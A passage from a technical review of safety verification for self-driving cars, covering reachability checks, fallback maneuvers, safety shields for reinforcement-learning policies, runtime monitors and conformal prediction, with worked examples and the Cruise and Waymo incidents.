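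The pedestrian scene also shows a weakness in the guarantee. A man looking at his phone walks along the sidewalk and then crosses the road. The thesis treats crossing in front of a passing car as illegal, so the standard prediction would have left it out. Pek removed that rule for this pedestrian in advance and suggests that a separate prediction program could decide when to remove it. The guarantee would then also depend on that program, which might fail to remove the rule for a pedestrian who is about to cross illegally.

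Pek and Althoff also tested the method in 127 drives with a real BMW, and the car avoided a collision in all of them. For some drives, they wrote a planner that chose speeds at random and weaved from side to side. In one, this planner accelerated toward a foam car without reacting to it, and the fallback stopped the BMW directly in front of it. For safety, the moving vehicles in these tests existed only in the car's computer.

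Pek and Althoff also measured how often the verifier would intervene, since one that intervened constantly would be of little use. They recorded a person driving a 17-kilometer route between Munich and a nearby town, then ran the checks on the recorded data, treating the driver's current steering and acceleration as the plan. On the drive with the most interventions, 6,056 of 6,157 checks passed, or 98.4 percent.

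About half of the 101 failures were justified, mostly because the driver was following too closely. Among the rest, the most common cause was that the prediction did not yet include right-of-way rules. In some cases, the software also failed to find a safe fallback when one existed. The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 percent. That is tolerable, but the driver had the right of way on most of the route, and unnecessary interventions could be much more frequent at unprotected left turns.

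The prediction took 20 milliseconds on average, and planning the fallback took another 16. A car at 50 km/h travels about half a meter in those 36 milliseconds.

### Planning around hidden areas

The verifier can compute reachable sets only for detected road users. To account for undetected ones, Pek and Althoff place an imaginary stationary obstacle at the edge of the car's view, which forces the car to drive slowly enough to stop within the visible distance. This covers a stalled car around a bend, but it doesn't account for someone walking out from behind a van.

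Suppose the hidden end of the crosswalk is 10 meters away, and the car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². At speed v, it can stop before the crosswalk if

0.5v + v²/16 ≤ 10,

which holds up to about 9.3 m/s, or 33 km/h. With braking of only 4 m/s², as on a wet road, the limit is 26 km/h. It also falls as the car gets closer. At 5 meters, even with good brakes, it is about 21 km/h, so the car has to keep slowing down until it can see past the van.

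The car can proceed once it sees enough empty space. If it needs 2.8 seconds to get past the crosswalk, a pedestrian walking at 2 m/s could cover 5.6 meters in that time, so at least that much space beside the car's path must be visibly empty. For a child running at 4 m/s, the distance is 11.2 meters. The verifier can also use what the car saw earlier. If a stretch of sidewalk was empty half a second ago, a person walking at 2 m/s can have moved at most one meter into it since then.

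Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, combine this kind of tracking with a planner that allows for hidden road users. The planner builds a tree of possible speed profiles and extends a branch only if that branch avoids a collision when traffic develops as predicted and nobody new appears. The car must also be able to stop safely from the end of the branch, whatever comes into view.

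This approach was tested in a simulation of a car nearing the crest of a hill at about 15 m/s, where its view shrinks from 50 meters to 15. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay, it must slow to about 11 m/s by the time it can see only 15 meters ahead, so that it can stop for a stationary vehicle.

A planner that ignored hidden vehicles could not stop in time for one behind the crest. Adding a verifier prevented the collision, but after two seconds the car braked hard even if the road was empty, then accelerated sharply until the verifier restricted it again. The new planner slowed down early enough that the verifier didn't need to intervene, which is easier on passengers and on drivers behind. The test involved only one lane and assumed that the car perfectly detects everything in its line of sight.

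In their review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this approach as proactive. A reactive system prepares a response to an event such as a cut-in and uses it once it detects the event. A proactive planner at the left turn would prepare one plan in case the oncoming driver yields and another in case the driver keeps going. Both plans must start with the same movement because the car cannot yet know which one it will need. Zheng and colleagues find that methods for physical hazards typically come with formal guarantees. For scenes unlike the training data, or scenes whose meaning the car has to interpret, developers still rely mostly on tests.

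### Faster checks with a neural network

Detailed reachability calculations can be far too slow for a moving car. In *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, Fan, He and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate a conventional reachability program. The conventional program took about 10 seconds to compute one step of a vehicle's motion, and the network took about 0.1 seconds. In 200 randomly generated simulations, half with one vehicle and half with two, both methods always gave the same result on whether a maneuver was safe.

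The guarantee no longer holds with this approximation, because a reachable set must contain every position that a road user could reach, and the network's sets covered on average only 95 to 99 percent of the reference sets. In the earlier example, the oncoming car's possible positions after two seconds span 16 meters. If the network left out 5 percent at the near end, the car could be 0.8 meters closer than the verifier had calculated.

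The 200 agreements don't make up for this. They show with 95 percent confidence only that the two methods disagree in fewer than about 1.5 percent of such cases, which is too weak a bound for a car that needs several checks every second. Fan and colleagues also have the car brake as soon as a check fails, without first verifying that braking is safe, so the induction argument doesn't apply to their system.

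A developer could restore the guarantee by proving a limit on the network's error and enlarging its sets by that amount. A learned approximation can also help where mistakes only make the ride less comfortable. Nyberg and colleagues propose using one to estimate how the verifier will respond to later parts of a plan, while the exact check still decides what the car does next. Simpler models of motion also save time. Pek and Althoff compute their prediction in 20 milliseconds without a neural network by using rough sets that are larger than the true ones.

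### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these fallbacks end with the car stopped. The industry uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a self-driving car should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The risk is minimal only compared with the alternatives. Stopping in the lane may be the best choice after a brake fault, while a car with a failing sensor may do better to pull over first.

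On October 2, 2023, an attempt to reach a minimal risk condition made a crash in San Francisco much worse. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard and steered right but still hit her. It stopped, but Fortune (2024) reported that its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. The robotaxi then began to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. The recall notice from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, describes the error as pulling out of traffic when the car should have remained stationary.

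*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) traces the dragging to a maneuver meant to improve safety, which went wrong because the car had not detected the person under it. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the software lost track of her after the first driver hit her and did not detect her later, even though her legs were partly visible in one camera's view.

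Online verification would probably not have prevented the dragging. A verifier checks a path against the road users that the car has detected, and the car no longer detected the woman, so the pullover could have passed. The induction argument would have allowed the car to stay where it was, but also to follow any new plan that passed the check. Only a separate component could have caught the error, by detecting that the car's model of its surroundings was wrong.

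*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests the simpler precaution of keeping the car still after it hits a pedestrian until a remote worker confirms that it is safe to move. But waiting for a person can cause trouble, as Waymo found on December 20, 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a San Francisco power outage. But the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of robotaxis stopped in the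 middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. The outage also disrupted mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns of what hundreds of immobile robotaxis could do during an earthquake, flood or fire.

A developer can keep stopped cars out of the way of emergency vehicles by excluding places such as intersections and fire station exits from the invariably safe set, since the definition already requires a place where the car is allowed to stand. Accounting for the rest of the fleet is harder. The induction argument covers one car at a time, but the power cut affected many cars at once, and a spot that is harmless for one stopped car may not be harmless for ten. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing the street could then mean moving them in a particular order,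 which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

Waymo eventually paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park. It has since begun giving them information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. The cars should wait less as a result, but they will also make some decisions without a person's approval, and requiring that approval might have kept the Cruise car from moving.

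## Restricting a learned policy to verified actions

A fallback maneuver protects the car when its policy proposes a dangerous action, but a policy trained without the verifier may need that protection very often. A developer can instead use a safety layer, which some papers call a shield or safety filter, to restrict the policy to verified actions both during training and on the road. Even random driving early in training then causes no collisions, provided that the assumptions about other road users hold.

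Restricting a learned policy to verified actions can severely limit the car's progress. In an experiment with recorded city traffic, a safety layer eliminated the collisions that the policy caused, but the policy then completed fewer than a third of its trips.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches the left turn, and the verifier finds that the vehicle must brake at 3.4 m/s² or harder, but the policy's first choice is to hold speed. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) distinguish three ways to correct this choice in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*.

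Masking removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses. If the policy selects from accelerations of 0, ±1, ±2 and ±4 m/s², and the verifier rejects all but braking at 4 m/s², the policy has to choose that action. When several actions remain, masking scales up their probabilities by the same factor so that they add up to 100 percent. If a policy would accelerate with probability 50 percent, hold its speed with 30 percent and brake with 20 percent, and the verifier rejects accelerating, the probability of holding speed rises to 60 percent and that of braking to 40 percent.

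Replacement checks the action the policy chooses and, if it fails, substitutes a safe one. The substitute can be a random safe action or the fallback, which here might be full braking at 8 m/s². Projection substitutes the safe action closest to the policy's choice, so the car brakes at 3.4 m/s².

All three can give the same guarantee, because none executes an unverified action. Each still needs a verified fallback for when no other action passes verification.

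Masking requires the verifier to check every action, which is possible for a list of 64 actions but not for a continuous range of steering angles. Replacement requires only one safe action. Jin and colleagues describe replacement as often the easiest method to implement and cite a benchmark in which it performed best.

Projection requires a description of the whole set of safe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) assumes that this set is convex, meaning that any mix of two safe actions is also safe. At an intersection, it may be safe to brake and pass behind an oncoming car, or to speed up and pass ahead of it, but not to hold the current speed. A convex set of safe actions can include only one of these two options, so the projection layer must exclude the other.

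### Control barrier functions

Projection needs a formula for which actions are safe, and a control barrier function can supply one. It assigns each state a number h, which is negative only in unsafe states. For a robot at position p and a round obstacle with center c and radius r, *A Differentiable Interior-Point Method in Single Precision* (2026) uses h = ‖p − c‖² − r². An action is allowed if

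dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that action, and α is a positive constant. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative.

For a car that must be able to stop within d meters, a suitable function is h = d − v²/(2b), the distance left over after braking from speed v at rate b. The condition then limits the car's acceleration a to

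a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

If the car is 12 meters from the conflict area, is moving at 10 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², then h is 12 − 6.25 = 5.75 meters. With α = 1 per second, the acceleration limit is 8 × (0.575 − 1) = −3.4 m/s², the figure used above. As long as h is not negative, meeting the limit never requires more than full braking, so the car can always comply.

At each step, the safety layer solves a small optimization problem:

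minimize ½(a − a_policy)² subject to dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where a_policy is the acceleration that the policy proposed. If the proposal meets the condition, it is the solution. Otherwise the solution is the limit itself. With several controls, this becomes a quadratic program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. The constant α affects the driving style. With α = 2, the limit rises to 1.2 m/s², so the car may hold its speed for now but has to brake harder later.

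Engineers sometimes relax the condition so that the problem always has a solution. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a neural network as the barrier function and penalizes violations of the condition rather than forbidding them, so the filter no longer excludes unsafe actions.

Moving traffic makes it much harder to find a suitable function, because h also has to account for what other road users may do. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff tested an earlier highway barrier method by Wang, which assumes that the cars ahead may brake as hard as they can but will stay in their lanes. In their example, this prediction was good enough over 0.4 seconds, but over one second it missed a car changing lanes.

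In tests of the barrier method with random actions, the ego vehicle caused a collision or left the road more often as the plan got longer. A layer based on reachable sets had no such failures at any length tested. The comparison disadvantages the barrier method because its optimization problem suits a single time step. The difference may also come mostly from the predictions.

### Effects on training

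In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff trained policies on recorded German highway traffic with and without masking. With masking, the policies needed one million training steps instead of three million, since no time was lost to crashes. But each step took 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112 because the verifier had to check every possible action, so training took about 16 times as long overall.

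The policies also came to depend on the layer. When the team switched it off for the test, policies trained with it collided in 23 to 27 percent of scenarios, compared with about 1 percent for policies trained without it. The protected policies had never experienced a dangerous situation, so they had not learned to avoid one. A policy trained this way therefore needs the layer to work reliably whenever it drives.

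Adding the layer only after training worked just as well in this study. Once it was added, policies trained without it caused no collisions and reached the goal in 87 percent of scenarios, compared with 87.5 and 75.4 percent for the two policies trained with it. Training in a simulator needs no protection, so a developer can leave the layer out during training to save computing time.

Projection creates a different problem, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. In the braking example, proposals of 0, 1 and 2 m/s² all become −3.4 m/s² and receive the same reward, so the policy can't learn from the reward that 0 was closer to being safe than 2. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the size of the correction.

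The harm from aliasing depends on where the developer places the projection. It can be treated as part of the simulated world or built into the network as a final step. In the second design, the training algorithm calculates how a small change in the proposed action would alter the executed action, and for many unsafe proposals the change would have no effect. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing hurt this design more, but that with a suitable penalty it could match or beat the first. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable result is the same for both.

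A correction can also take a policy into situations absent from its training data. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, studied this with robot arms trained on human demonstrations. On three simulated tasks, the unprotected policy succeeded in 91 percent of attempts on average. With a control barrier function that pushed the arm away from a moving object, success fell to 4 percent. With a filter that only slowed or stopped the arm along its intended path, success was 69 percent. A car can often brake along its planned path in the same way, but this is unsafe if it would stop in the oncoming lane.

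### Three intersections in Aachen

Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, applied masking to city intersections. Their policy normally picks one of 64 actions every 0.4 seconds. One action is the fallback, and each of the other 63 combines a lane choice (left, right or stay), a direction at the next intersection and one of seven accelerations from −4 to 4 m/s². A conventional planner turns the choice into a path, and the layer adds a final maneuver in which the car either brakes to a stop at 8 m/s² or accelerates out of the intersection as hard as it can and then brakes.

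An action must pass two checks. The lane check requires a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and, for a lane change, from the vehicles in the new lane. The intersection check calculates the earliest time another vehicle could reach the area where its path crosses the ego vehicle's. The check treats the area as occupied from then on, and the ego vehicle's path, including its end, must stay out of it.

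Suppose an oncoming car is 30 meters from this area at 10 m/s. At a steady speed it would arrive after 3 seconds. If it accelerated at 8 m/s² up to 50 km/h, it would arrive after 2.2 seconds, so the ego vehicle may enter only if it can clear the area by then. Otherwise it has to wait, even if the other driver is slowing down to let it through.

The team made 1,966, 1,904 and 959 scenarios from recordings of three intersections in Aachen, Germany. In each scenario, they removed one recorded vehicle and had the policy drive from that vehicle's first position to its last. They trained the policy on 70 percent of the scenarios and tested it on the rest, about 1,450. The policy earned 50 points for reaching the goal. It lost 50 for a collision, 10 for running out of time, and 10 whenever the fallback was the only action left.

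The team also trained policies with only one check each to see what each check contributes. The table shows how often each policy reached the goal in the test scenarios and, in parentheses, the share of scenarios in which it caused a collision.

| Checks in use | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Lane only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
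| Intersection only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both | 29.9% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.0%) | 28.8% (0.0%) |

Only the full layer eliminated collisions. On its own, a result of zero collisions in about 1,450 scenarios would show with 95 percent confidence only that the collision rate is below about 0.2 percent. The proof is stronger evidence, and the test mainly suggests that the software implements it correctly. The count excludes collisions that others caused, such as a recorded car hitting the ego vehicle from behind. This is reasonable because a recorded car can't brake for a new obstacle, but it means the study can't measure how often a car that stops unexpectedly would be hit in real traffic.

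The intersection check accounts for most of the lost progress. Adding it to the lane check lowered the share of completed trips by 29 to 46 percentage points. The lane check alone raised that share at two of the three intersections, apparently because the policy learned faster with fewer and better actions to choose from.

Krasowski and colleagues attribute the caution mainly to their parameters. The checks also ignore traffic signs and lights, so a car that must yield blocks the ego vehicle as much as a car with priority does. A more flexible verifier, with more kinds of fallback, would have been too slow for training.

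Even these results come from a simplified version of city traffic. The team removed all pedestrians and cyclists, gave the policy exact positions and speeds, and included no hidden areas. They dropped scenarios in which the car could not guarantee its safety from the starting state, or another vehicle appeared close by during the first planning cycle. They also left out a fourth, more complex intersection because the protected policy mostly stopped there. The corner with the van would add a pedestrian and a blocked view, both of which would make the layer even more cautious.

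Other researchers have started on sensing problems. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) develops shields that tolerate delayed observations and tests them in CARLA.

### Better results on the highway

Wang and Althoff report that their safety layer gives guarantees without impairing performance. They used highway recordings. Their policy outputs a continuous sequence of controls for the next two seconds, and the layer projects it onto the nearest sequence that avoids every reachable set and ends in an invariably safe state. During training, the policy with the safety layer never caused a collision or left the road, and it learned much faster than the policy without it.

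The main difference from Aachen is probably that a highway has no crossing paths. The Aachen results fit this explanation, since the lane check, which deals with much the same problem as a highway layer, reduced performance little or not at all.

The method may have helped too. In the earlier masking study, also on German highways, the share of trips completed fell from 95.0 to 87.5 percent with one type of network and from 97.1 to 75.4 percent with another. The policy in that study could choose from only a few high-level actions, so the layer often had to reject a whole maneuver where a slight correction might have been enough. The studies also used scenarios of different lengths, so their results don't show how much each factor matters.

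The claim that performance is unimpaired is based on learning curves from the training scenarios, after the team removed the 16.5 percent in which the layer could find no safe plan at the start. The layer took 473 milliseconds on average, but the car was supposed to replan every 400 milliseconds. Wang and Althoff expect to speed it up by removing slow parts of the software. If someone's illegal driving leaves no safe plan, the guarantee no longer applies, and the car continues with its previous plan, then brakes or accelerates as hard as it can.

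### Accepting a small probability of collision

A layer can be less restrictive if it tolerates some risk. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) limits a policy to actions that satisfy a temporal-logic formula with a chosen probability. Its example is a left turn without traffic signals, with one other car and one pedestrian. The formula is "no collision until the goal", and the required probability is 0.9999.

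For every state s and action a, their program computes P(s, a), the highest probability of reaching the goal without a collision after taking that action:

P(s, a) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) × max P(s′, a′).

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The program starts with a value of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, then repeats the calculation until the values settle. The policy may choose any action whose value exceeds 0.9999. If no action does, it must take the safest one available.

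The transition probabilities Pr(s′ | s, a) include the model of other road users. In this study, the pedestrian moves at 0, 1 or 2 m/s, chosen at random at each step. Suppose an action leads to a collision only if the pedestrian moves at 2 m/s for nine steps in a row. Under the model, the chance of this is (1/3)⁹, or about one in 20,000, so the action passes. But real people who walk fast tend to keep walking fast. If one person in ten keeps moving at 2 m/s for all nine steps, the true risk is one in ten. A child running at 4 m/s has a probability of zero in the model and so doesn't affect the result.

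The threshold is also weaker than it looks, because P(s, a) assumes that the car drives as safely as possible after the action. But the trained policy chooses again at every step and may take a small risk each time. If it took a risk of 0.00009 at each of 28 steps, every action would meet the threshold, but the total risk would be about 0.25 percent, or 25 times the intended limit. The guarantee would carry over to the trained policy only with a stricter threshold or a limit on the risk of the whole trip, although Bouton and colleagues state that it does carry over.

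In 10,000 simulated turns with both a car and a pedestrian, the restricted policy had no collisions and took 28 steps on average. An unrestricted policy took 22 steps and collided in 0.96 percent of turns. The restriction reduced progress much less than in Aachen. Raising the collision penalty was no substitute for the restriction. When the penalty was five times the reward for reaching the goal, the unrestricted policy never left its starting position. However, the simulated road users followed the same kind of model that the layer used, so the test doesn't show how the policy would perform among real road users.

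The method scales poorly because the program needs a value for every combination of states. With positions in 2-meter steps, the ego vehicle has 204 possible states, the other car 793 and the pedestrian 145, which makes about 23 million combinations. A second car would raise this to almost 19 billion.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by splitting a busy scene into small ones, each with one car, one pedestrian and one obstacle. It computes an action's probability of success in each small scene and uses the lowest. The method is fast enough to make ten decisions per second with about seven cars and one pedestrian, but it doesn't bound the risk in the full scene. If five cars each pose an independent risk of one in 10,000, the total risk is about five in 10,000, but the method's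 estimate is still one in 10,000.

The tests included noisy sensors and hidden road users, and the restricted policies had no collisions in 10,000 simulations. Five neural networks estimated where hidden cars and pedestrians might be. The probability calculation assumes exact positions, so it doesn't cover errors in these estimates.

Newer work evaluates the safety of whole maneuvers instead of single steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) introduces a method that learns how safe each maneuver is and steers training toward the safer ones. The method considerably reduced violations in LogiCity, a simplified city simulator, but has not yet been tested in a more realistic simulator such as CARLA.

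### Making progress as well as staying safe

A safety layer, or shield, can leave a car stuck even when a safe route exists. Jin and colleagues show this in a small grid world where new obstacles block a policy's usual path to its goal. A simple shield replaces each unsafe move with a stop, so the policy keeps proposing the same move and never reaches the goal. Their predictive shield instead simulates the next few moves with the shield switched on and updates the policy's estimates of which moves lead to the goal. When it looked slightly further ahead, it found a route about 6 percent longer than the best possible one.

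Moving obstacles are much harder to handle. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of the grid. Jin and colleagues therefore don't claim that their shield finds the best route among moving obstacles. The same growth in possible positions delayed the protected policy in Aachen.

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) combines a fallback controller that provably reaches the goal, though perhaps slowly, with a faster learned policy. A second network, trained alongside the policy, estimates future reward. The wrapper uses the learned policy only when this estimate exceeds its previous best by at least a fixed amount, or at random with a probability that shrinks over time.

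The proof works because the learned policy can take over only a finite number of times. Suppose the highest estimate so far starts at −40, can never exceed 0, and must rise by at least 0.5 for each non-random use of the policy. There can then be at most 80 such uses. The random uses also end, with probability 1, because their probabilities add up to a finite total. After that, only the fallback controls the system, and it is proven to reach the goal from any starting state.

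This theorem doesn't rule out a collision on the way, and Malaniya and colleagues state that their wrapper doesn't prevent such violations. They tested it on four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, none of which involved traffic. A car would need a fallback that provably avoids collisions and reaches its destination. At an unprotected left turn, no such fallback exists without an assumption about gaps in traffic, because a steady stream of oncoming cars can keep a yielding car waiting indefinitely.

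## Monitoring whether the assumptions still hold on the road

A safety layer can check an action only against the road users in its data. If the perception software overlooks a cyclist, the layer may approve a left turn into the cyclist's path. The proof behind the layer is still correct, but one of its assumptions no longer holds. A runtime monitor checks for violated assumptions while the car drives and triggers the fallback maneuver when it finds one.

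Monitors work well for some assumptions, such as that the brakes work. In a city, the most important assumption is that the car has detected everyone nearby. Current monitors for this assumption either miss many failures or raise so many false alarms that the car could hardly drive.

### What a monitor can observe

The guarantees for planned paths and actions share four assumptions about the real car and its surroundings.

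| Assumption | What a monitor can observe | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects every relevant road user | Laser reflections with no matching object, objects that vanish between frames | A person whom every sensor or program overlooks |
| Measured positions are accurate within a stated bound | Differences between sensors, jumps too fast for any car or person | An error that all sensors share |
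| Others stay within the assumed limits | Their measured speed and acceleration | A violation that has not happened yet |
| The brakes work as modeled | The gap between commanded and measured braking | A slippery road, until the car brakes hard |

Assumptions about the brakes are the easiest to monitor. Suppose a proof assumes that the car always achieves at least 90 percent of the braking it commands. If the command is 4 m/s², the speed must fall by at least 0.36 m/s every tenth of a second, and a smaller drop triggers an alarm. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method that derives such checks from the verified model and proves them correct. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to cases where the sensors measure only part of the state. However, braking at 2 m/s² doesn't show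 whether the road has enough grip to brake at 8 m/s².

Perception is harder to monitor because the car never has access to the true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a "perception contract", which lists the outputs that the perception software may return for each true state. Engineers can then prove that the car stays in its lane as long as every output is on the list. But a monitor in the car can't look up the right list without the true state, so it has to rely on indirect signs.

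Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems. Only 8.5 percent of the labels they gave these assumptions concerned sensing or perception, while 53.8 percent concerned the mathematical model. The researchers suggest that many analyses assume accurate sensing without stating it.

A car can also drive safely in a place where it should not be. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a small simulated pilot in which a learned highway policy drove missions with random faults. A layer that checked only local driving risk detected none of the faults. When the system checked each command against the mission, it detected 89 percent.

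### Signs of an unfamiliar input

Many perception failures happen on out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the training data. Detecting them is the most studied part of monitoring for neural networks, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) stresses that it is only one part.

One method compares the outputs of several networks, say five, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. If they all place a cyclist between 11.9 and 12.1 meters away, the scene probably resembles the training data, whereas estimates ranging from 9 to 15 meters suggest that it does not. Five networks take five times as much computing as one, and because they learned from the same recordings, they can all make the same mistakes.

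Another method measures how far a scene is from the training data. As a network processes a scene, it produces thousands of intermediate numbers. The monitor compares these with stored numbers from training scenes and raises an alarm if even the closest match is far away. This works only if scenes that are dangerous for the network also produce unusual numbers.

A monitor can also check consistency between sensors and over time. For example, a laser scanner may detect a solid object where the camera network detects only empty road, or a pedestrian may disappear from the data in the middle of a street. Such a check might have raised an alarm in the Cruise crash, when the software lost track of the woman after the first impact.

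### Why a network can be confidently wrong

A network's own confidence is a poor warning sign because it comes from the same weights as the answer. Suppose a network computes a score z for "pedestrian" and converts it into a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A familiar image with z = 2 gives a confidence of 88 percent. Far from the training data, a ReLU network's score changes linearly along a given direction, so an input three times as far out in the same direction can give z = 6 and a confidence of 99.8 percent, even though training never tested the network on such inputs.

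If the network misses a pedestrian, it may produce no detection, and so no confidence score to check. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) used the highest confidence score in each frame to warn of missed objects, and it did worse than chance. They think this is because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and so are more likely to include one that the network detects with high confidence.

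Methods that estimate uncertainty have a similar weakness. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, point out that developers tune these estimates on data they assume is representative. In a rare scene, such as a snow-covered intersection, predictions can become much less accurate while the predicted paths still look plausible and the reported uncertainty stays low.

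### Detection and false-alarm rates

Yatbaz and colleagues built TRIM, a monitor for a network that finds objects in laser scans. TRIM summarizes the network's intermediate values over four successive frames and estimates whether the network has missed a road user within 50 meters ahead and 5.5 meters to either side. The test used 6,019 frames of recorded city driving, about 15 percent of which contained at least one miss.

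When the team set TRIM to catch 95 percent of the frames with a miss, it also raised an alarm on 75.9 percent of the frames without one. Out of 1,000 frames, about 153 would contain a miss, and TRIM would flag 145 of them along with 643 others. An alarm would therefore raise the probability of a miss only from 15 to 18 percent. At a setting that catches half the misses, the false-alarm rate was still 23.9 percent. Many of the missed objects were probably no danger to the car, but the monitor doesn't separate them from the dangerous ones. Yatbaz and colleagues offer TRIM as one lightweight signal among several, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

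Guo and Su monitor predictions of other vehicles' paths instead. Once a vehicle has moved, the car can compare its real path with the predicted one. Their monitor collects these errors in blocks of 50 and updates a running score:

W = max(0, previous W + D − ζ),

where D measures how much the latest errors differ from those on familiar data, and ζ is a small allowance for normal variation. An alarm follows when W exceeds a threshold b. They prove that the average time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially with b, while the limit on the detection delay grows only in proportion to b.

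When the monitor detected 95 percent of unfamiliar scenes, its false-alarm rate was 24 percent on highway recordings, 31 percent in mixed city traffic and 39 percent in dense city traffic. The researchers created the unfamiliar scenes by shifting recorded paths by half a meter on average, which more than doubled the prediction errors. The rates may differ for real snow or a real emergency vehicle. The monitor is also slow by design. If errors arrive ten times a second, a block takes five seconds to fill, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 meters. The monitor may be fast enough to detect a change in the weather, but not a child running into the road.

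Some recent driving models explain each planned path in words, which allows another consistency check: whether the path matches its explanation. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 explanations from Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 and judged a third of them unreliable, mostly because they described things the camera images did not support. In the remaining 100 cases, the path did not match the explanation in 26. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. In this sample, even a perfect check for mismatches would therefore catch seven of the nine unsafe paths and raise 19 unnecessary alarms.

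### Conformal prediction

None of these warning signs comes with a limit on how wrong a prediction can be. Conformal prediction provides one, with a stated probability, and works with any predictor. Suppose a developer wants a region that contains a pedestrian's actual path over the next three seconds with 99 percent probability:

1. The developer collects 999 recorded cases that the predictor did not learn from. These are the calibration cases.
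2. For each case, a program finds the largest distance between the predicted and the actual position at any moment in the three seconds.
3. It sorts the 999 errors and takes the 990th smallest, for example 0.8 meters.
4. On the road, it draws a circle with this radius around each predicted position. The circles form a tube around the predicted path.

With n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate α, the program ranks the calibration errors from smallest to largest and takes the one with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 999 cases and a miss rate of 1 percent, that is the 990th error. If a new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 errors, so the chance that it is among the lowest 990 is at least 99 percent. This calculation does not require a model of how pedestrians walk.

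The guarantee requires the new case and the 999 calibration cases to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 cases is equally probable. Independent cases recorded under the same conditions meet this requirement, but 999 consecutive frames from one drive do not, because they show nearly the same scene. Calibration on summer recordings gives no guarantee for driving in snow, because the conditions differ.

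The 99 percent is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) gives a formula for a single set. With 999 cases, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true coverage is at least about 98.4 percent. Coverage is also averaged over situations, so if one pedestrian in a hundred is a running child, the tube could fail for every running child and still reach 99 percent overall.

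At ten predictions a second, 99 percent coverage means an average of one miss every ten seconds for each pedestrian. Some misses are harmless, since the pedestrian may be walking away from the car, but the rate is far too high for a guarantee. Coverage of 99.9999 percent would reduce it to one miss in about 28 hours. This requires at least 999,999 calibration cases. With fewer, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of errors, and the radius becomes infinite. With exactly 999,999, the radius is the largest error in the set, so one faulty recording could make the tube too wide to be useful.

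### Using the regions in a reachability check

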